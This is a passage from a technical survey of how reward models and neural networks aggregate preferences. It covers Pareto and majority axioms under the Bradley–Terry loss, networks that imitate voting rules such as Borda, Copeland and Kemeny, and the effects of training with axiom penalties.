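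### Polynomials and small networks

More flexible reward models can still violate both axioms. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. Their proof requires ℓ to be strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

For degree 1, their construction needs only four alternatives. Two voters care only about a feature x, the third cares only about a feature y, and all of them want more of it. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the alternatives, as pairs (x, y), are approximately

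(0, 0), (δ, δ), (1.52, −2.04) and (1.88, −2.75)

where δ is a small positive number. Everyone prefers (δ, δ) to (0, 0). The last two alternatives have more of x but much less of y, so the majority ranks them at the top and the third voter ranks them at the bottom. If δ were zero, the loss would be lowest at the reward −x − y, which gives the four alternatives the scores 0, 0, 0.52 and 0.88. This reward satisfies the majority on the last two alternatives by penalising both of the features that voters value. As long as δ is below about 0.014, the minimiser still scores (δ, δ) below (0, 0).

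For higher degrees, Hollender and Kraiczy add alternatives at points where −x − y already gives each one its best possible score. With enough of these points, no other polynomial of that degree achieves the same scores, so the model cannot adjust its scores for the unanimous pair. The construction uses eight alternatives for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10.

The two responses in the unanimous pair are near-duplicates in these examples, and with δ below 0.014, the reward model misorders them by less than 0.03. This error would hardly matter if the model scored only the alternatives in the data, but it can be large on other responses. For example, the same model scores a new response at (1, 1) about two points below (0, 0), although all three voters prefer (1, 1).

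Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, if the network's parameters stay within certain finite bounds. The networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. The proof's construction uses 27 alternatives for width 2, 1,683 for width 10 and about 1.5 billion for width 1,000. Smaller examples may exist, but for wide networks this proof has little bearing on datasets of realistic size. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

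### Choosing which responses to compare

Developers can also influence which comparisons raters make. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, with linear rewards, the minimiser satisfies Pareto optimality if the differences between the two feature vectors in each comparison all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. The guarantee covers every pair of responses, including pairs that raters never saw. It requires at least two voters whose weight vectors point in different directions, and a loss that is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable with a positive slope at zero.

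The proof starts with a weight vector that contradicts some unanimous preference. One can always rotate this vector closer to every voter's weight vector at once without changing its length. If the comparisons are evenly spread, the rotation lowers each voter's share of the loss, so the original vector was not optimal.

Because the data is symmetric, the weight vector that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss points in the same direction as the average of the voters' weight vectors, after each is scaled to length 1. If every voter prefers one response to another, this average also gives that response the higher score.

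For the two groups in the six-alternative example, the average is about (−0.12, 0.63). A reward model with these weights ranks c′ above c, as everyone wants, but it also ranks b above a, although two thirds of the voters prefer a. So even with ideal data, the loss can violate pairwise majority consistency, and Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for a wide class of strictly convex losses. They also doubt that the axiom is desirable here. With two groups of voters, the axiom requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, so if one group's share grew from 49% to 51%, the result would switch from the other group's preferences to its own.

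Dong and colleagues describe the paper as showing that a reweighted Bradley–Terry loss can enforce both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. But the paper's revised version supports only Pareto optimality under ideal data and does not guarantee pairwise majority consistency.

Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a case with evenly spread directions but unequal lengths in which two groups of voters rank a pair the same way and the minimiser ranks it the opposite way. In the one-voter example, rescaling all three differences to the same length puts c back above b, but by only 0.0002. Two of the three differences still point in almost the same direction, and giving the judgement of a over b 1% more weight would put b ahead again.

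Rescaling the differences is easy, but covering every direction is much harder when responses have many features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest checking the data for over-represented directions and then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. They leave open how many comparisons this would take and report no experiments.

### A repair without a loss

Ge and colleagues also look for a better rule, first by changing the loss to penalise only disagreements with the majority on each pair. This restores pairwise majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule based only on which side has the majority can guarantee Pareto optimality.

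The proof is a larger version of the example with a*. It uses four features and nine alternatives, one of which, c*, can never come first in a linear model, so any rule must put another alternative above it. For each alternative that could be placed above c*, Ge and colleagues find a profile of five voters who all prefer c* to that alternative. The majorities are the same in all these profiles, so a rule that uses only the majorities must return the same ranking for each. Whichever alternative it ranks above c*, it overrules every voter in at least one of the profiles.

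The repair is to give the rule the unanimous preferences as well. Ge and colleagues' method, leximax Copeland subject to PO (Pareto optimality), is limited to rankings that a linear model can express and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it fills first place with the alternative that has the highest possible Copeland score, then does the same for second place, and so on. At least one such ranking always exists, because every voter's own ranking qualifies. For the six alternatives above, the method returns a, a′, b, b′, c′, c.

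The method satisfies both axioms. An alternative that a majority of voters rank first comes first in the method's ranking, and the winner still wins if a voter moves it up. Computing the ranking requires solving a series of linear programs, which are optimisation problems that standard software solves efficiently. Each one checks whether any weights put a given alternative in the next place.

However, it violates separability, the axiom that if two groups of voters each produce the same ranking, the combined group must produce it too. Kemeny's rule, restricted to expressible rankings, satisfies separability and pairwise majority consistency but can violate Pareto optimality. A smooth approximation of Kemeny's disagreement count would therefore not restore unanimity for a linear model, even though it avoids the problems of convexity.

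Using the method to train a language model raises other difficulties. Voters do not have to rank everything, but the developer must know which alternative the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous. The developer can estimate the majorities from a sample of raters, but a single mistaken label can hide a unanimous preference. Any weights that produce the right order satisfy the linear programs, so the gaps between scores are largely arbitrary, but training on expected reward depends on them. Finally, the guarantee covers only the alternatives in the data.

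### Richer representations

In practice, developers usually adjust the features during training too, so a reward model may learn to distinguish responses that it once treated alike. To study how this affects the fit, Dong and colleagues split the excess loss, which is the model's loss minus the loss from predicting every win rate exactly, into two parts. The embedding loss comes from responses that the features fail to distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from win rates that no single list of scores can match. They call the tension between the two the representation–rationalizability trade-off.

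In one example, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₁, each two thirds of the time. The features of the three responses are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature cannot distinguish y₁ from y₃. On average, y₁ and y₃ win half their comparisons with y₂, so the model fits the averages perfectly and the whole excess loss is embedding loss. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but because the preferences form a cycle, its best fit scores them equally, and the whole excess loss is agreement cost.

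The total is the same in both cases, 0.057 for each comparison between different responses. Adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss, because a model can always ignore the new ones. Dong and colleagues prove that as the representation becomes finer, their lower bound for the embedding loss never rises and their lower bound for the agreement cost never falls, which is weaker than proving that the total rises.

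They tested this on synthetic preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. In their synthetic tests, each larger representation contains all the smaller ones, so the rise in loss at high dimensions must come from how they constrained, fitted or estimated the scores. Limited data could cause a similar rise in a real system, but that would be a sampling gap, not a gap at the minimum.

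The split also applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Rawat points out that DPO has the same aggregation problem because it still uses an implicit reward.

The trade-off is no reason to prefer a coarse representation if the goal is to respect unanimity, because a model that cannot distinguish a from b has to score them equally even if everyone prefers a. If the features are rich enough to give every compared response its own score, and comparisons are equally frequent, the Bradley–Terry loss satisfies Pareto optimality. Pooled preferences may still contain cycles, but if each voter ranks the alternatives, a unanimous pair cannot be part of a three-way majority cycle. When everyone prefers a to b, anyone who prefers b to c also prefers a to c, so a majority for b over c implies a majority for a over c.

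None of these papers measures how often a deployed reward model overrules a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and Dong and colleagues used general-purpose sentence encoders and measured excess loss, not violations of unanimity. A direct test would collect judgments of the same pairs from several raters, or under several written principles, and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response unanimously judged worse. Some of these violations could come from noisy labels or incomplete training, so the count alone would not show how many would remain at the exact minimum of the loss.

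## Imitating a voting rule without acquiring its axioms

Networks trained to imitate a known voting rule pick the rule's winners most of the time, yet they break axioms that the rule satisfies on every profile. This happens because training doesn't reach the exact minimum of the loss over all profiles, where the networks would reproduce the rule and all its axioms. A linear reward model, by contrast, can go against voters' unanimous preference even at the exact minimum of its loss.

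The practical reason to imitate a rule is speed. As An and Du point out, Kemeny's rule is slow to compute, while a trained network needs only one fast pass. Researchers also train networks on rules that are easy to compute, such as Plurality and Borda, so that they can check every answer.

### One profile at a time

The binary cross-entropy loss compares the network's outputs with the known rule's winners on one random profile at a time.

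Plurality, Borda and Copeland all satisfy Pareto optimality, so a network that elects the same winners as one of these rules on a profile also satisfies the axiom there. A network that elects the wrong winners on 5% of profiles can therefore violate Pareto optimality only on those profiles.

Neutrality relates each profile to all its relabelled versions. With seven alternatives, there are 5,040 versions, counting the original. Suppose a network picks the wrong winner on one version in each group of 5,040. Its accuracy is 99.98%, but comparing each profile with all its relabelled versions would reveal a violation of neutrality every time.

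A network can also be inaccurate but perfectly neutral. On random profiles with up to 55 voters and five alternatives, Hornischer and Terzopoulou found that Borda and Copeland elect the same winners 85.7% of the time. A network trained to imitate Copeland that instead computed Borda exactly would be wrong on the other 14.3% of profiles, but it would never violate anonymity or neutrality. The cross-entropy loss depends on how often and how confidently a network errs, not on whether its errors are consistent across related profiles.

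### Accurate but not neutral

In their first experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou trained three architectures to imitate Plurality, Borda and Copeland. The multi-layer perceptron, a network of fully connected layers, takes the profile as input in one long vector. The convolutional network processes the profile as an image and detects patterns along each ballot and across voters. The word-embedding network averages the ballots' vectors, which makes it anonymous by design.

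They repeated this with four ways of drawing profiles. Under impartial culture, every voter's ranking is uniformly random. The Mallows distribution clusters rankings around a reference ranking, and the urn distribution makes each voter more likely to repeat an earlier ballot. The Euclidean distribution places voters and alternatives at random on a plane, and voters prefer the alternatives closest to them. Each profile had between 1 and 77 voters and between one and seven alternatives. Training took 15,000 steps of 200 profiles each, three million in total.

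To test an axiom, Hornischer and Terzopoulou drew 400 profiles to which it applied. For neutrality, they randomly relabelled the alternatives in each profile 50 times and counted a violation if the network's winners failed to change accordingly even once. They tested anonymity the same way, reshuffling the voters 50 times.

The word-embedding network trained on Plurality elected the wrong set of winners on 4.6% of profiles but violated neutrality on 19.5%. The neutrality figure comes from a single training run, and with 400 test profiles its sampling error is about ±4 percentage points. But the pattern held for all the rules, architectures and distributions tested.

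| Axiom | Trained networks compared with the rules they imitate |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Large losses for all networks |
| Anonymity | Large losses for the perceptron and the convolutional network, usually smaller than their neutrality losses |
| Pareto optimality | No violations found |
| Condorcet principle | Small losses after training on Copeland, mixed results after Plurality and Borda |
| Independence | Gains after training on Copeland, mostly similar to the rule after Plurality and Borda |

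The result for Pareto optimality is weaker than it looks. A network can violate this axiom only when it picks the wrong winner, and an alternative that every voter ranks below the same rival is rarely close to winning. The test also used only profiles in which all voters ranked some pair of alternatives in the same order. Under impartial culture, fewer than 1% of such profiles have more than ten voters, so the test covered mostly small elections.

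Avoiding an alternative that all voters rank below another is easier than identifying it. Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2016), in *Neural networks would ‘vote’ according to Borda’s Rule*, trained networks to pick out the only such alternative. With three alternatives, the networks were right more than 99% of the time. With five, they were right 68% to 85% of the time, depending on the number of voters, even after training on 20,000 profiles.

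Hornischer and Terzopoulou connect the neutrality losses to the known result that no rule that always elects a single winner can be both anonymous and neutral. Suppose one voter ranks A above B and another ranks B above A. Swapping the names A and B gives the same two ballots in the opposite order, so an anonymous and neutral rule must elect both. Plurality, Borda and Copeland do this, and the networks can too, since they elect every alternative with an output above 0.5. The result therefore doesn't force a network to violate either axiom, but a small error can still cause a violation. If the word-embedding network gives A 0.52 and B 0.48 on these ballots, it elects only A, and it still elects only A after the swap, when neutrality requires it to elect only B.

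### What the neutrality test measures

Hornischer and Terzopoulou caution that the neutrality violations can look either surprisingly frequent or surprisingly rare. They look frequent because a network that accurately imitates a neutral rule might be expected to be neutral. But neutrality requires consistent answers on 50 relabelled versions of each profile, while accuracy requires only one right answer, so the violations can also look rare.

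A calculation helps decide between the two views. If a network with 95.4% accuracy made its errors independently, it would be right on 50 relabelled versions in a row with probability 0.954^50, or 9.5%. The word-embedding network passed the test on 80.5% of profiles.

The 9.5% applies only to elections with many alternatives. An election with three alternatives has only six labellings, so the network has a 75% chance of getting them all right. With four alternatives the chance is about 37%, and with one the network cannot fail. Averaged over elections with one to seven alternatives, independent errors would give a pass rate of about 48%. Assigning all the errors to elections with four or more alternatives barely changes this figure.

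The network's actual pass rate is still far higher, so its inconsistent answers must be concentrated on a minority of profiles. On most profiles, it treats all the relabelled versions alike. It has therefore learned a nearly neutral function, although the loss does not directly reward neutrality.

A small defect can produce such figures. One example is the Borda count with half a point added to A's total. Borda scores are whole numbers, so this changes the result only when A ties for first place, by making A the sole winner. In simulated elections with five alternatives and seven voters, Burka and colleagues found that Borda had no unique winner 12.1% of the time. A is involved in about two fifths of these ties, so the modified rule elects the wrong set of winners on about 5% of profiles. But it violates neutrality on all 12.1%, because whenever there is a tie, some relabelling gives the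 name A to one of the tied alternatives.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou conclude that their networks are not right for the right reasons. The violations prove that the networks are not exactly neutral, but a slight bias in close elections can cause violations, as can a failure to learn the rule. Counting how many of the 50 relabellings fail, and measuring how close the election was each time, would help distinguish these explanations. A single random relabelling can fail on at most 9.2% of profiles under impartial culture, because each failure requires a wrong answer on the original profile or the relabelled one, and the network is wrong on 4.6% of each.

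However, even a slight bias matters to the candidates, because a candidate's position in the input vector could decide a close election. A developer who knows only the network's accuracy would have no reason to suspect the bias.

### Adding relabelled copies to the data

A developer can try to repair this with data augmentation, which adds more examples of the symmetry to the training data. If A wins on some profile, the developer swaps the names A and B throughout and adds the new profile with B as its winner. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tested this method in their second experiment, with up to 55 voters and five alternatives.

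In one version of the experiment, a network was trained on sampled profiles and then copied. One copy continued training on relabelled versions of the profiles it had already seen (augmentation), and the other on the same number of fresh samples. Fresh samples almost always gave the convolutional and word-embedding networks better neutrality, but the results for the perceptron were mixed. Augmentation sometimes also reduced accuracy, by up to 10% for the convolutional network after 1,000 steps.

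In the other version, each batch contained a fixed percentage of fresh samples, and the rest were relabelled copies of them. With fewer than 10% fresh samples, accuracy and neutrality were poor. Above that level, accuracy varied by no more than 5%. Neutrality was either equally stable or, with negligible exceptions, best with no copies. Tests of the anonymity axiom with reshuffled voters led to the same conclusion.

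This is less surprising because the profiles were drawn under impartial culture, which makes every relabelled version of a profile as likely as the original. Fresh samples therefore already represent all versions equally, and each one also adds an election that the network has not seen in any form. Each relabelled copy enters the loss as a separate example, and no term compares the network's output on the copy with its output on the original. A designer can add such a term, as Hornischer and Terzopoulou do for anonymity in their third experiment, but the training is then no longer pure imitation.

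The perceptron and the word-embedding network were almost as accurate with augmented data, made up of 10% fresh samples and 90% relabelled copies, as with fresh samples alone. Augmentation is therefore useful when profiles come from real elections and are scarce, but it does not make the networks more neutral than the same amount of fresh data would.

More data may not help some of the networks. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also cross-validated on 100,000 Plurality profiles, repeatedly training on nine tenths of them and testing on the rest.

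| Architecture | Accuracy on training profiles | Accuracy on unseen profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Convolutional network | 97.4% | 97.0% |
| Word-embedding network | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The word-embedding network did no worse on unseen profiles than on its training profiles, so its remaining errors came from incomplete training or from the limits of the network itself. Only the perceptron did considerably worse on unseen profiles.

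### A pull towards Borda

When a network has too little data to learn a rule exactly, it may approximate a different rule. Burka, Puppe and colleagues (2020), in *Voting*, trained small perceptrons on Condorcet, Borda or Plurality winners and compared their choices with several rules. They drew profiles under impartial culture, with three to five alternatives and 7, 9 or 11 voters. After training on 1,000 profiles labelled with Plurality winners, the networks agreed with Borda more often than with Plurality:

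| Alternatives | Voters | Agreement with Borda | Agreement with Copeland | Agreement with Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 95.6% | 94.4% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 7 | 83.7% | 80.5% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 7 | 70.1% | 66.6% | 59.9% |
| 5 | 11 | 61.7% | 60.8% | 53.0% |

In the last row, the network imitates all three rules poorly, though it comes closest to Borda. But it was closer to Borda than to Plurality at every sample size up to 3,000, and adding another layer did not help.

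Burka and colleagues suggest that the structure of their networks suits the linear structure of the Borda count. They encode each ballot as a list of ones and zeros, one for each pair of alternatives, showing which of the two the voter prefers. The Borda score of an alternative A is then a sum, the number of entries that favour A. A's Plurality score is the number of ballots on which every entry involving A favours A, and no weighted sum of the entries can compute that.

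A weighted sum of pairwise comparisons can only approximate Plurality, and the best approximation is Borda. With three alternatives, Plurality gives 1, 0 and 0 points for first, second and third place. The least-squares fit over random ballots gives 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6. These values are equally spaced, so summing them over voters ranks the alternatives in Borda order. The same holds for any number of alternatives, because by symmetry the fitted score for an alternative must give equal weight to each of its own comparisons and no weight to comparisons between other alternatives. A network that has learned only the linear part of Plurality therefore elects the Borda winner.

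The disadvantage disappears with a different encoding. Hornischer and Terzopoulou's input vector has an entry for each alternative at each position on each ballot, so A's Plurality score is also a plain sum of A's first-place entries. Their networks learned Plurality more accurately than either of the other rules.

When a network is trained on Condorcet winners, whether it agrees more often with Borda or Copeland depends on the number of training profiles. With four alternatives and 11 voters, it agreed more often with Borda up to about 1,100 profiles. At 3,000 profiles, it agreed with Copeland 97.2% of the time and with Borda 91.3%. With five alternatives, it still agreed slightly more often with Borda at 3,000 profiles (89.2%, compared with 88.4% for Copeland). Burka and colleagues stress that with enough data the network must converge to the rule it was trained on. Its closer agreement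 with Borda is therefore due to limited training data, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss produces the Borda order even at its exact minimum.

A network can agree with a voting rule on most profiles and still follow a different rule when the two conflict. Burka and colleagues (2016) separately examined the 2% to 6% of profiles where the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner differ. With three alternatives and 11 voters, a network trained only on Condorcet winners chose the Borda winner on 81% of these profiles. Because such profiles are rare, errors on them add little to the loss.

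That figure depends heavily on the details of training, though. The 2020 paper replaces the earlier results and uses different software. In the same setting, its networks agreed with Copeland more often (97.6%) than with Borda (94.5%).

A tendency to resemble Borda may also explain some of the gains Hornischer and Terzopoulou observed. In one case, the rule satisfied the Condorcet principle on 73.25% of profiles and the network imitating it did so on 79.75%. Of the three rules, only Plurality scores that low, and Borda satisfies the principle much more often. Borda also satisfies independence more often than Copeland (37% against 28% in their tests), and every network trained on Copeland satisfied independence more often than Copeland itself. Hornischer and Terzopoulou did not test this explanation.

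### Building the symmetry in

A designer can also choose an architecture that satisfies an axiom whatever its parameters are. *Learning to Elect* (Anil and Bao, 2021) does this for anonymity with three networks that treat the ballots as a set. The simplest, DeepSets, applies the same small network to each ballot, pools the outputs, for instance by adding them, and passes the pooled result to a second network. The order of the ballots cannot affect the pooled result, as with the word-embedding network's average. The other two, Set Transformers and graph isomorphism networks (GIN), also combine information across ballots before pooling.

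Anil and Bao compared these with a perceptron of similar size (about ten million parameters), which they trained for three times as long. The elections had up to 99 voters and 29 candidates, or ten candidates for Kemeny's rule. The table also includes Maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is the best.

| Network | Plurality | Borda | Copeland | Maximin | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
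| Set Transformer | 100% | 99% | 82% | 80% | 94% |
| GIN | 100% | 99% | 81% | 77% | 82% |
| DeepSets | 100% | 96% | 83% | 78% | 89% |
| Perceptron | 100% | 95% | 81% | 75% | 76% |

Building in anonymity clearly helped with Kemeny's rule but made almost no difference for Copeland. The three set-based networks share this symmetry, but their accuracy on Kemeny's rule differs by up to 12 percentage points, so the symmetry is only part of the explanation. These accuracies are not directly comparable with Hornischer and Terzopoulou's, because Anil and Bao removed elections with tied winners for every rule except Kemeny's. For Kemeny's rule, their solver did not efficiently detect all the tied winners, so some predictions counted as errors may be legitimate winners.

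Set-based networks also accept any number of ballots, unlike the perceptron, whose input has a fixed size. On elections with 150 to 199 voters, more than in training, the three networks found the Borda winner 95% to 99% of the time. Accuracy barely fell on these larger elections, although An and Du describe generalisation in this work as depending critically on changes in the distribution and size of profiles.

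Accuracy was higher on real preferences from three datasets than on the synthetic elections. DeepSets, for example, found the Copeland winner at least 98% of the time. Anil and Bao suggest that the synthetic winners are harder to determine because no candidate is obviously preferred. Their explanation fits the idea that networks err mostly in close elections, although the real elections also had far fewer candidates, ten at most.

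None of these architectures guarantees neutrality. The word-embedding network is just as anonymous as DeepSets, and it violated neutrality on almost a fifth of profiles. Neutrality can be added after training by averaging, which Hornischer and Terzopoulou use in their third experiment. Let f be the network's output before the sigmoid, with one number for each alternative. The averaged output for alternative a on profile P is

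g_a(P) = (1/m!) · Σ_σ f_σ(a)(σP)

where σ runs over all m! relabellings of the m alternatives. In words, the developer runs the network on every relabelled version of the profile, looks up the output for a under its new name each time, and takes the mean. If someone relabels the profile first, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so each alternative keeps its value under its new name. The result is exactly neutral for any f, and if f is anonymous, so is g.

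Averaging over every relabelling of the alternatives takes 120 runs of the network with five alternatives and 5,040 with seven. Averaging over every order of the voters is impossible, since 55 voters have about 10^73 orders. Hornischer and Terzopoulou tried a random sample of 120 combined relabellings and reshufflings on a perceptron trained with axiom penalties, but it still violated neutrality on 13% of profiles and anonymity on 10%. Anonymity therefore has to come from the architecture, while full averaging can make the network neutral if there are few alternatives.

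A network can be anonymous and neutral without being a good voting rule. One that always elects every alternative has both properties, but it violates Pareto optimality whenever voters unanimously prefer one alternative to another. Anil and Bao left the worst-case behaviour of their networks for future work and warn against relying on the networks before it is analysed. For Plurality, Borda and Copeland, a developer can avoid the problem by computing the rule directly. The case for imitation is stronger for Kemeny's rule, but even the best of these networks failed to match the solver's winner in 6% of synthetic elections.

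## Training on penalties for broken axioms

A network can learn from the axioms themselves instead of copying the winners of a known rule. In their third experiment, Hornischer and Terzopoulou draw random profiles, compute a penalty for each chosen axiom from the network's outputs, and train the network to minimise the sum of the penalties. The profiles have no correct winners attached, so the network can learn a voting rule that nobody has written down.

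### From axiom to penalty

Let y(P) be the list of numbers that the network outputs for profile P, one for each alternative, before the sigmoid σ and the 0.5 threshold turn them into winners. These are the penalties:

- Anonymity: (1/N) · Σ KL(y(P), y(πP)), summed over N random reshufflings π of the voters.
- Condorcet principle: KL(y(P), e), where e is 1 for the Condorcet winner and 0 for every other alternative. Without a Condorcet winner, the penalty is 0.
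- Pareto optimality: Σ σ(y_b), summed over all pairs where every voter prefers a to b.
- Independence: Σ KL((y_a, y_b) at P, (y_a, y_b) at P′), summed over N random pairs a, b. For each pair, P′ is a random rearrangement of the ballots in which every voter keeps a and b in the same order.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σ p · ln(p/q), is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. The outputs y are not probabilities, and Hornischer and Terzopoulou do not specify how they convert them. The calculations below assume the usual conversion, softmax, which divides e^y for each alternative by the sum of e^y over all alternatives.

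The anonymity penalty measures how far the network's outputs move when the ballots are reshuffled, but the axiom only requires that the winners stay the same. Suppose a reshuffling moves the sigmoid values of two alternatives, B from 0.51 to 0.49 and C from 0.49 to 0.51. The winner changes, but the penalty is only 0.003. If B's value instead moves from 0.99 to 0.80 and C's from 0.01 to 0.20, B still wins, but the penalty is 0.06. The penalty also covers only the sampled reshufflings. If one reshuffling in a hundred changes the winner, the network breaks the axiom at that profile, but a sample of ten has a 90% chance of missing it.

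The divergence in the printed Condorcet formula is infinite unless the network puts all its probability on the Condorcet winner, so a working version has to swap the divergence's two arguments. The penalty is then −ln of the Condorcet winner's softmax share. This share depends only on the differences between the outputs, but whether a candidate wins depends on how high its own output is, so adding 5 to every output can turn one winner into several without changing the penalty.

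The Pareto penalty is closer to its axiom because it uses the same sigmoid values that decide who wins, and it needs no reshuffling. But it depends on unanimous pairs, which are rare. Random profiles with up to 55 voters and five alternatives contain 0.15 of these pairs on average, and half of them come from single-voter elections.

The independence axiom only forbids a loser from becoming a winner while its order relative to some previous winner stays the same on every ballot. The independence penalty also punishes changes that leave both alternatives losing. It can also miss violations. Suppose a and b have outputs of 1 and −1 before the rearrangement, and 3 and 1 after it. At first only a wins, and afterwards both win, which breaks the axiom. The penalty is still zero, because the difference between the outputs is 2 in both cases.

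### Electing nobody, or everybody

By the letter of the definitions, a network that never elects anyone satisfies four of the five axioms on every profile. It satisfies anonymity and neutrality because reordering the voters or renaming the alternatives changes nothing, Pareto optimality because no alternative wins against a unanimous preference, and independence because no loser becomes a winner. It fails only the Condorcet principle, so it averages 80% over the five axioms. That is slightly higher than the 79.8% average in Hornischer and Terzopoulou's tests for Anti-Plurality, which elects the alternative with the fewest last places.

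To prevent this, the loss includes a "no winner" penalty equal to 0.5 minus the highest sigmoid value, or zero if that value is above 0.5. The table shows three possible outputs for the seven ballots from the beginning, where C is the Condorcet winner and every voter prefers B to D.

| Outputs for A, B, C, D | Winners | Condorcet penalty | Pareto penalty | No-winner penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
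| −6, −6, −1, −6 | none | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 6, 1 | all four | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.75 |
| −1, −1, 0.5, −1 | C | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.78 |

Only the last network elects the right winner, but it has the highest sum. The network that elects nobody has the lowest, even with the extra penalty. A perfect network would have a lower sum than all three, because the sum approaches zero as C's output rises and the other outputs fall. Before training gets that far, however, a lower sum does not guarantee better decisions. Hornischer and Terzopoulou report that their networks have a negligible chance, if any, of failing to name a winner.

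A rule can also avoid the independence penalty by electing every alternative, because the axiom applies only where some alternative loses. A network that outputs the same positive number for every alternative on every profile therefore has no anonymity, independence or no-winner penalty.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou ran an ablation study, removing penalties to see which ones mattered. They trained the word-embedding network on every combination of the Condorcet, Pareto and independence penalties, always together with the no-winner penalty, and averaged its outputs over all relabellings of the alternatives. The best combination was Condorcet plus Pareto. The three combinations without the Condorcet penalty all gave poor results.

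When independence was the only axiom penalised, the loss was indistinguishable from zero. Hornischer and Terzopoulou also mark cases where independence applied to too few test profiles for an estimate. By their definition, the network in these cases elected every alternative on almost all profiles, as it learns to do when trained on independence alone.

Training did not converge with the Pareto penalty, whether alone or combined with the independence penalty. One likely reason is that giving every alternative a value of 0.5 avoids the no-winner penalty and incurs a Pareto penalty of only 0.07 per profile. At 0.5, a tiny change in the outputs switches the network between electing nobody and electing everybody. The Condorcet penalty prevents both outcomes because it is the only one that requires a particular alternative to win and all the others to lose.

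### The third experiment

The main experiment used up to 55 voters and five alternatives, and ran for 15,000 training steps of 200 profiles each. The multi-layer perceptron and the convolutional network trained on the no-winner penalty and all four axiom penalties. The word-embedding network, which is anonymous by design, trained only on the no-winner, Condorcet and Pareto penalties. None of the networks had a penalty for violating neutrality.

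The table gives the percentage of applicable test profiles, drawn under impartial culture, on which each network or rule satisfied the axiom. Stable Voting, which Holliday and Pacuit proposed in 2023, always elects a Condorcet winner and uses the sizes of the majorities when there is none.

| Network or rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet | Pareto | Independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
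| Perceptron | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 | 77.1 |
| Convolutional network | 85.2 | 67.2 | 92.0 | 100 | 39.5 | 76.8 |
| Word-embedding network | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 | 81.7 |
| The same, averaged over relabellings | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 | 87.6 |
| Copeland | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28.0 | 85.6 |
| Borda | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 | 86.5 |
| Kemeny | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 39.2 | 87.9 |
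| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 | 88.6 |

Without averaging, the networks satisfied neutrality on only 67% to 76% of profiles. Neutrality did not collapse completely, and the theorem about omitted attributes does not apply here because neutrality does not compete with the penalised axioms for a limited resource. Even with a penalty for breaking anonymity, the perceptron satisfied that axiom on only 77.8% of profiles, hardly more than its score on neutrality. The convolutional network did better on anonymity (85.2%) than on neutrality, but so did the networks trained only to imitate known rules. Measuring how much the anonymity penalty contributed would require a run without it.

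The figures for independence are low partly because the test is strict. With five alternatives and one winner, it checks 1,024 rearranged profiles and counts a single failure as a violation.

The averaged word-embedding network performs about as well as the best known rules. When Hornischer and Terzopoulou averaged five checks, the network scored 88.5%, compared with 88.1% for Stable Voting and 86.3% for Borda. The comparison is too noisy to rank them precisely. The percentage for each check comes from 400 profiles, so the sampling error on independence is about ±5 points, which alone shifts the average by ±1 point. The network also scored higher than Stable Voting on Euclidean profiles, but lower on Mallows and urn profiles.

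They also argue that the network learned a new rule. Their text says it chose a different set of winners from each of the compared rules at least 9.3% of the time, though their table implies 9% for Black's rule (91% agreement). Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, agrees with Stable Voting 95.7% of the time, so the network differs more from each compared rule than these two rules differ from each other.

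However, most of the differences are in how many alternatives win. The network elects exactly Borda's winners on 89.5% of profiles, only some of them on 4.4%, and all of them plus others on 4.3%. On the remaining 1.8%, each elects an alternative that the other rejects. For the other four rules in the comparison, this figure is between 1.8% and 3.4%.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou give an example with eight voters in which the network elects a, while Borda, Copeland and Stable Voting elect b. Four voters prefer a to b and four prefer b to a. The network assigns 0.51 to a and 0.49 to b, and the Borda scores are 20 for a and 21 for b. The network's choice is reasonable, but the example shows a disagreement about a very close election more than a new voting principle.

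### When the axioms conflict

By Arrow's theorem, no rule can satisfy anonymity, Pareto optimality and independence on every profile. The Condorcet principle also conflicts with independence, as shown by Condorcet's example of three voters with the ballots A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B.

If every voter moves C to the bottom, A becomes the Condorcet winner, so A must win and B must lose. No voter has changed the order of A and B, so by independence B must also lose on the original ballots. Moving A to the bottom rules out C in the same way, and moving B to the bottom rules out A. A rule that always satisfies both axioms would therefore have to elect nobody on the original ballots, which the no-winner penalty discourages.

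The network cannot meet every requirement, and the axioms do not determine which one it should break. It could elect somebody on the original ballots and break independence, elect nobody, or break the Condorcet principle on the altered ballots. Minimising a sum of penalties selects the compromise with the lowest total, which depends on the weight of each penalty.

Even a slight change in weights can change the winner. Suppose one penalty pulls an alternative's value p towards 1 and another pulls it towards 0, and their weighted sum is

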